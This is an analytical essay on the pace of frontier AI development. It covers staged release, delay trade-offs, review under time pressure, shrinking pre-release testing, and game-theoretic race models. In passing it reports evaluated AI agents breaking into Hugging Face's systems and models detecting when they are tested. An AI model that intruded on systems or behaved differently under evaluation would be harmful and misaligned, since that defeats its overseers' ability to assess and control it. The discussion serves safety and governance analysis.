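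Frontier developers make a similar point in defence of releasing systems in stages. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) held that laboratory work can't reveal every way people will use or abuse a model, so developers have to learn from real use. In 2019 OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November so that it could look for misuse between releases. When it published the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Developers could not gather this kind of evidence if purposes had to be settled before anyone built anything.

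What a stage can teach depends on its size. If each user has an independent chance *p* of suffering some harm, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of revealing a harm that affects one user in a million. Release to 100 million users would produce about a hundred cases. Staged release therefore works well for common harms that appear quickly, but badly for rare or slow ones. A rare and catastrophic harm may first appear at full scale.

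It can't prevent harm that happens before release, either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amin and colleagues discuss the incident mainly as a leak of access tokens and other secrets. It also shows that a system can do damage while its developers are still finding out what it does. They leave this out, though it would help their argument most.

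Another way to learn is to build a system and study it without releasing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once the real system exists, because researchers can then probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He suggests that developers move quickly to that point and then pause briefly before full use. This challenges the rule about compute, because the most useful knowledge would come only after most of the compute had been used for training. But the plan assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it and will let bad results delay them.

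No method can remove all the limits of foresight. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of the century's main challenges. People can prepare for hazards of a kind they already understand. For other hazards, they need ways to notice and respond to surprises, which they can set up in advance without knowing what the surprises will be.

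### What waiting costs

Bostrom writes mainly about the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with a failing heart who has to decide whether to risk surgery, because waiting is dangerous too. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

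His simplest calculation supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy young adult, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

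that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk drops to a third.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. People who want to settle purposes first are usually asking for a shorter wait, and its effect on life expectancy can be estimated from the same assumptions. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year. If the risk of catastrophe at launch is 20% today, waiting a year increases average life expectancy as long as the risk falls by about two percentage points, to below 18%. A year of consultation that left the design and safeguards unchanged would not achieve that reduction.

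The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's survival, and that other factors would matter for the best timing overall. His 2003 paper argued that, when future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Jonas's principle also gives weight to future generations, and anyone who shares that outlook will find it absurd to accept a risk anywhere near 97%. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom maintains that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

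Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it ends. These are good objections to stopping all work until everyone agrees, but they are much weaker against deliberating while engineers build, which delays nothing unless people find a reason for delay.

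### Whose judgement counts?

Even if people could foresee enough and had time to wait, they might disagree about what AI should be for. Amin and colleagues propose that an independent oversight board approve the values behind a model. But somebody has to appoint the board and tell it whose values to consider. General-purpose models make it harder to settle on a purpose because, as Lazar notes, people can in principle use them for anything. A board could spend years deciding what such a model is for and still fail to anticipate most of its uses. It would more easily agree on a few things the model must not do.

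People who accept the same facts can still disagree. If each person's risk of death stays constant from year to year, someone who can expect eight more years has roughly a one-in-eight chance of dying during a one-year delay, compared with about one in sixty for someone who can expect sixty. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A board of healthy, well-paid professionals might in good faith choose a delay that hospital patients would reject.

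Disagreement can also be a reason to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals can agree to share power most easily while none of them knows who will win. A country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, even though the expected share is the same. If its benefit grows with the square root of its resources, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. A country that has already won has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are hard to make credible, so the value of an early agreement depends on how well it can be enforced.

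This reasoning suits questions about procedure better than questions about values. Citizens who will never agree on whether to create digital people may still agree that no company should decide it alone. Lazar argues that a developer that aims to build superintelligence without considering how the public could control it already puts democratic freedom at risk, even if the system turns out to be safe. Before training starts, the public can ask the developer how it could control such a system, because the question concerns existing institutions.

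### Keeping technologies correctable

David Collingridge did not think better foresight could resolve the dilemma named after him. He regarded many decisions about technology as decisions under ignorance, in which people can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. In *The Social Control of Technology* he advised keeping technologies correctable by favouring options whose faults people can discover quickly and repair cheaply, even when another option looks better on current forecasts. Lead in petrol was one of his examples of a technology that was hard to correct. Carmakers and refiners had designed engines and refineries around it, so removing it meant changing those as well.

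In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge listed features that make a technology inflexible, including large units, high capital costs, long construction times and dependence on special infrastructure. AI data centres have most of these, although their chips can switch between tasks. His work therefore gives some support to caution about compute, but for a different reason from the one in *The Moral Check*. A company that has borrowed heavily to build one very large data centre will find it harder to change course than one that adds capacity in smaller steps, whatever purposes it wrote down beforehand.

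Correctability has limits, because a society can't learn from a mistake that destroys it, and the most capable systems may be the hardest to correct. Wiener compared such systems to slaves, whom a master wants to be both intelligent and obedient, and wrote that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. If he was right, a developer can't assume that a stronger model will be as easy to shut down or retrain as the last one, and has to test this for each system.

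Collingridge's remedy can be combined with early deliberation. In the inequality *k* + *d* < *e*, staged release can shorten *k*, the time until harms become visible, and correctability lengthens *e*, the time until change becomes too expensive. Deliberation takes *d*, but people can do part of it before any harm appears. Let *d*₁ be this part, which includes deciding who may withdraw a system and on what evidence. Let *d*₂ be the part that has to wait for the harm itself. If people finish *d*₁ within *k*, control comes cheaply when

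*k* + *d*₂ < *e*.

This version of the argument survives the objections. Before a developer commits compute to a much more capable system, it can agree with its overseers on what the system must not do, who can stop the system, and how to undo its effects. They don't have to foresee everything or agree on all of the system's purposes, and they can do much of the work without a pause. Lazar compares this kind of preparation to standard operating procedures, which people write in advance and adapt once they know what they are facing.

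The stricter demand, that people settle purposes completely before they act, is right for steps that nobody can reverse. Publishing the parameters of a model that could help someone make biological weapons is such a step, and so is giving a machine control of weapons that act faster than any commander can. People who want to take such a step should have to show that it is safe enough, even though waiting has the drawbacks that Bostrom describes. The same applies to running a system that its developers may be unable to shut down, since every other safeguard depends on their being able to correct the system.

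None of this shows that scaling as a whole has to wait. That depends on whether *k* + *d*₂ is still longer than *e* once people have done the early work. The sum probably isn't longer for a biased hiring tool, because an employer can stop using it within weeks of learning about the bias. It may well be longer for AI that speeds up its own development, in which case preparation alone would not give people enough time to respond.

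## How speed weakens review inside organisations

Somebody inside the company has to carry out whatever people decide in advance about a system. Engineers read code before it goes into use, testers look for dangerous abilities, and managers judge whether an odd result should delay a release. These people can do their jobs less well when work speeds up, even if they are conscientious and nobody tells them to cut corners.

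### When work arrives faster than people can check it

Suppose ten reviewers each spend 20 hours a week checking their colleagues' work and take an hour over each item. Together they can check 200 items a week. In general, *n* reviewers with *h* hours a week each, who spend *t* hours on an item, can keep up with *a* new items a week only if

*a* × *t* ≤ *n* × *h*.

If output then doubles to 400 items a week while the number of reviewers stays the same, and they still spend an hour on each item, the queue grows by 200 items a week. After ten weeks, a new item has to wait another ten weeks for review. The reviewers can stop the queue growing by spending half an hour on each item. Otherwise the organisation has to let half the items through unchecked or have software check them.

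Delays begin before reviewers reach their limit, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, a reviewer who can check *c* items a week and receives *a* takes 1/(*c* − *a*) weeks on average to return one. A reviewer who can check 20 items a week and receives 16 takes about a quarter of a week to return each one. If the reviewer receives 19, each takes about a week, and colleagues start asking when they will get an answer.

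Halving the time reviewers spend on each item more than doubles the share of faults they miss. Suppose an hour's review finds 80% of faults, and a reviewer is equally likely to notice a remaining fault in any minute. Half an hour then finds 1 − √0.2, or about 55%, so the share missed rises from 20% to 45%. With twice as many items to review, the number of missed faults rises about 4.5-fold. If reviewers instead spent a full hour on half of the items and ignored the rest, the number would rise sixfold, unless they were good at picking out safe items to ignore.

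Pressure to work faster is likely to shorten reviews before anyone decides to shorten them, because everyone waiting for an answer can see a backlog, while a hasty review looks much like a careful one in the records.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company through this kind of change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it merges into the main version.

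The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose use stayed the same. In the tenth month, output per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. They cautiously estimate that AI use raised output about 1.5-fold and that company-wide trends accounted for the rest. Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

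| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention and dealt with the additional work by approving it.

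The first effect was a backlog. Before output surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The average delay across the company fell only because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review. Some of the drop in review was deliberate, since the company began to approve some changes automatically late in the study.

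Review thinned for everyone's work, and reviewers don't seem to have been more careless with code written by AI. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold with heavy AI use, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. This counts against the 4.5-fold rise in missed faults in the example above. One possible reason is that about half of all pull requests had already passed without comment before the target, so the loss of careful review may have been smaller than the doubled load suggests. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people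 would otherwise have found.

But developers only undo a change after somebody notices that it is bad, so the revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. It also doesn't measure whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues warn that a surge of new pull requests dilutes the rate, and that the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. The result is reassuring about faults that break a product within days, but it is weak evidence about rare security holes.

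The company sells customer-support software and does not develop frontier models. It had volunteered for an ambitious target and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. The review figures are also a before-and-after record of one organisation, with no comparison group. Even so, they are direct evidence that human review can weaken while the number managers watch keeps improving.

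### Shorter tests of frontier models

There are no comparable records for frontier developers, only accounts from people involved. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Testing of GPT-4 had taken six months, and TechBriefly reports that testers found some worrying abilities only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

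OpenAI disagreed. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI pointed to the time it saved by automating tests. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested intermediate versions of a model instead of the released one. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the versions were nearly identical.

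Automation weakens the comparison with GPT-4. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes an Anthropic employee starting a thousand copies of an AI program at once, each with instructions to hack a simulated target. A team that can do this can run more tests in a week than the GPT-4 testers could. GPT-4 was also a larger step beyond its predecessor than many later releases, so it probably needed a longer test.

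Some of the work has to happen in sequence, however. Testers give the model a task, study how it fails, give it better tools or instructions, and try again. If each round takes two days, testers can complete about 90 rounds in six months but only three in a week. A model that fails in the third round might succeed in the thirtieth. Short tests of dangerous abilities therefore tend to make a model look less capable than it is.

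METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. It later wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably bring out better performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also quotes METR's view that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

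Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July 2026 that some testers were still complaining of getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, a problem that more days would not help much. The size of the change is uncertain, because most of the testers who complain are anonymous and both they and the companies have an interest in how the public sees the matter. But reports spanning more than a year agree that testing time has shrunk.

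Developers have tried to improve access. OpenAI reports that it gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of its models with and without safety mitigations, so that they could measure the models' underlying abilities. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. Working inside the company could give assessors more time, because they could start before a model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks they must start that early, because he expects a dangerous model to do harm during training or internal tests.

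### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful once every new model does well on it. If one model scores 96% and the next 97%, the difference may be chance, and the second model could still be far more dangerous on harder tasks. METR has had this problem with its time horizon measurements, and Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine tests of hacking ability.

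Harder tests take time and money. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI systems, told Axios that the company had received a request for a "hard mode" of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, a hundred flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million, and that test might also become too easy for newer models.

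The results may also be a poor guide to behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems working together. Each step adds reasons for results to vary. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models are also increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not detect a test.

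Test designers are in the same position as the reviewers in the first example. With each new generation of models, they have more to check and each check takes longer. More staff would help only with tests that someone already knows how to write.

### Hurry, habit and gradual acceptance

Amin and colleagues go further and claim that speed narrows engineers' attention and leads human reviewers to approve work without properly checking it. They cite other work to support this claim and do not measure these effects in AI companies. Much of the best evidence comes from psychology and from accidents in other industries, so applying it to AI developers requires some inference.

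Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested how hurrying affects people's readiness to help. They told seminary students to walk to another building and record a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

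Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late. Some students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Almost all the hurried students later recalled that he might have needed help, but many had not thought so as they passed. Others seemed to decide not to stop, and arrived anxious. Darley and Batson attributed this to conflict more than callousness, because the students were hurrying to help the experimenter, who was relying on them.

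The analysis included only 40 students. Judging from the percentages, the hurried group must have had ten members, of whom one helped, so the true rate for hurried students could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, but 53% of students assigned the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. A larger experiment might have found a real effect, so this study does not show that thinking about ethics does nothing.

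A safety tester also differs from a student who meets a stranger, because the tester's job is to look for trouble. The experiment is more relevant to problems the tester was not assigned to look for. For example, a tester with two days to finish a list of hacking tasks may see the model do something strange in an unrelated file and not stop to find out what it means.

Habit can also weaken review, even when no one is in a hurry. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges during a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When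 the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of responses followed the advice.

These figures show how adding a check can increase the number of events people miss. Without the aid, students missed 3% of events. With it, they missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. If students respond to everything the aid flags, and it fails to flag 10% of events, they miss about 4% of all events (0.10 × 0.41), more than they missed without it. Under the same assumption, the aid helps only if it fails to flag fewer than about 7% of events.

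The participants were students in a laboratory, and the experiment did not vary how busy they were. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh varied this in another simulated flight. People caught nearly all failures of an automated system when watching it was their only task, but often missed them when they also had other tasks. Having other tasks is closer to the situation of a busy programmer who sees that an AI reviewer has already approved a change. Writing about their company, He and colleagues raise the same worry, though they did not test whether reviewers trusted the software too much.

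Over several years, an organisation can also change its idea of what is normal. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor had come to accept damage to these seals. The designers had assumed that hot gas would not erode them. When engineers found erosion in 1981, they studied it, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and approved further flights. Each time they found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

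She rejected the simpler explanation that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Most of them followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one. On the evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers advised against it because of the cold, but NASA officials challenged their evidence and the contractor's own managers overruled them. The shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38% (0.96²⁴).

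Frequent launches make this process more likely, because each success sets a precedent before anyone has fully studied the last warning. The same could happen at AI developers. If a company tests one model for three weeks instead of six and nothing bad happens, the next proposal to cut testing to two weeks will be judged against three weeks instead of six. Hobbhahn told Mint that without hard constraints, a company can easily reason that it needs to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race. This fits Vaughan's account, but Hobbhahn was describing a temptation. Showing that a company had given in to it would require internal records, and NASA's became available only after the accident.

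### When speed helps people find faults

Working faster can also make a product safer. If users report faults at random times and each repair goes into the next release, a reported fault stays in place for an average of three months at a company that releases every six months, and one week at a company that releases every two weeks. Frequent releases can also be smaller, which makes each one easier to check and undo.

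*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies this reasoning to safety practices. Karnofsky expects that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risk, so he would have companies adopt rough commitments early, see where they fail, and revise them often, as they do with products. On this view, a hurried first test is better than a perfect one that arrives after the model, provided the next test improves on it. Karnofsky presents this as an argument rather than a measured result, and he concedes that practices developed this way will often lack thorough justification.

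Releasing in small steps and learning from the faults is a good answer to anyone who wants reviewers to wait for complete knowledge. But reviewers' time is still limited, and someone has to read the fault reports and decide what to change. Nor does speed always bring smaller steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request nearly doubled in size as output grew.

Like staged release, fast iteration does little against harm that is rare or irreparable. For abilities that could cause such harm, testing before release is the most important safeguard, and a few days may not be enough for it.

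## How competition and moral hazard reward haste

Managers can have good commercial reasons to allow only a few days of testing, even when they know that may not be enough. People often use the term "moral hazard" for three different incentives of this kind, and a remedy for one can leave the others as strong as before.

Competition rewards a company for finishing before its rivals. An externality is a cost that an action imposes on people who have no part in the decision, such as the risk a dangerous system poses to people who never use it. Moral hazard, in the strict sense, means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A company might do this because it expects the government to rescue it, or because it knows it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage.

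### Why every company speeds up

Suppose three equally good companies compete for a market worth 60. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected winnings are 20. A company that cuts its testing doubles its odds against each rival. If only one company does this, its chance rises to one in two and its expected winnings rise by 10, to 30. Cutting testing also adds 30 to society's expected losses, but the company bears only 3 of that. It still comes out 7 ahead, so it cuts its testing.

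Its rivals have the same incentive. A company that stays careful while both others hurry has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth 12. If it hurries too, its chance returns to one in three, a gain of 8 for a cost of 3. Each company therefore gains by speeding up whatever the others do. But once all three have done so, nobody's chance of winning has changed. The gain of 10 has disappeared because it came entirely at rivals' expense, while the expected losses to society have reached 90.

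If the companies drew lots for the market, they would gain nothing by hurrying. If each had to pay for all the damage it caused, it would stay careful even in a contest, because the gain of 10 from hurrying is less than the expected loss of 30. A law requiring this might not work because of moral hazard. Suppose the expected loss of 30 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage worth 30,000, and the company is worth 3,000. A court can order it to pay for everything, but it can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 3, which is less than the 10 it gains by hurrying.

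### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race and builds the AI. With probability *s*, using the winner's safety level, the AI works. The winner then gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team therefore doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

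Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by *ε*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*).

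If the result is above 1, the teams take full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

More information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and two leading teams that can see they are close both cut their precautions.

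Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is when skill matters far more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The result about information depends on each team choosing once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking away. Information can encourage haste by showing a team how close the race is, but it can also support restraint by showing whether its rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for AI companies, which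 release new systems often and react to one another. It supports openness about the capabilities of systems that companies use only internally.

### Does a shared danger restrain a race?

One might expect companies to slow down if a catastrophe would ruin them along with everyone else. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would make no difference. In simplified form, suppose a company believes that its rival will launch a dangerous system if it doesn't. Let *V* be the value of being first, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *D* what a catastrophe would cost each company. Launching is worth *V* − *pD*. Waiting is worth −*pD*, because the rival's catastrophe would hit the company just as hard. The difference is

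(*V* − *pD*) − (−*pD*) = *V*,

however large *D* is. Tan uses the name "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies launch even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a safety threshold representing the state of safety research or institutions rises at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above it. When the risk above the threshold is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and when it is high, they do not race. A joint slowdown benefits the firms only if the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. If their profits would grow 10% a year in a race and 5% a year at the pace of safety research, the effective risk of disaster from racing must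 be at least 5% a year for a slowdown to be worthwhile.

The two models differ mainly in how the rival behaves. Tan's company is already in a race and assumes its rival will accelerate anyway, so waiting would save no lives. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm pause and start again, and a firm that pauses can count on its rival wanting to avoid disaster too. Restraint therefore depends partly on trust and partly on what executives believe about the risk. In the example above, executives who put the risk at 1% a year would keep racing whatever the true figure is.

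Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for pacing the frontier, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. People in such a race would be expected to do this, since each would prefer a slowdown that binds everyone but would lose by slowing alone. But critics warn that such rules could also protect established companies from newcomers, so the leaders' support is weak evidence of their motives.

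### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the contest for a prize and the externality of shared risk separately. In his model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. A company that devotes more finishes sooner, but it reaches each level of capability with less knowledge about safety. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value at the end, and finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

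Gan's papers are preprints, and their main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. In the group's scenario, three companies take 18 months at full speed, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The group puts the probability at 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and that their compute doubles every six months.

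The 18 months are therefore an assumption. The model calculates that the same period would take 69 months if one rule set the same research share for all three companies and maximised their joint payoff.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
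| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The gap comes from how much danger each month of delay has to remove before a company will accept it. Gan measures this with the catastrophe hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 of a percentage point, which is what the month costs them in later profits. A racing company requires a reduction of

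*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* a measure of how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With Gan's numbers this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much. The discount rate counts three times because each company bears only a third of the danger it adds. The rest, 7.5 points, comes from the contest.

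Removing the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But this share depends on the order of the steps. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger that its own research adds, removing the contest closes 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality explains more of the gap than the contest.

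Gan set *κ* so that racing companies would spend the 50% he had assumed, so the contest's large role is partly built into the model, and these percentages are not estimates for real companies. The method also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the other incentives alone then push companies past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, though he argues that a fast-takeoff scenario should be riskier than average. The common rule leaves out customers' gains from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so 69 months may not be the best length for society.

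A company that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three companies adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

### More companies and open publication

In Gan's model, each new competitor makes every company race harder, because there is another rival to take the prize from and each company bears a smaller share of the danger. This assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger, the others may slow down a little, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

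Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, the firms race towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Mergers might therefore slow the race, but they would also leave fewer people in control of a powerful technology, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

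Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings completely and immediately. No company could get ahead, because each finding would also advance every rival's systems. A company that did more research would therefore raise the danger from every company's systems, and it would have to take all of that added danger into account.

In practice, publication comes late, leaves a lot out, and helps foreign competitors. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) gives an example in which partial openness speeds up the race. If Meta publishes a model and Chinese companies learn enough from it to get closer to the frontier, OpenAI is pressed to move faster and take less care. Gan's result helps explain why companies race, but partial publication could have the opposite effect.

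### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no penalties for violations, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also provides for no common auditor or testing method.

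The Accord has no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Each company still gains as much as before by getting ahead. Audits could lower the risk by making companies spend more on safety. If all three spent 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But they would still put the other 75% of their compute into capability research. Under a common rule with the same spending on safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 4%.

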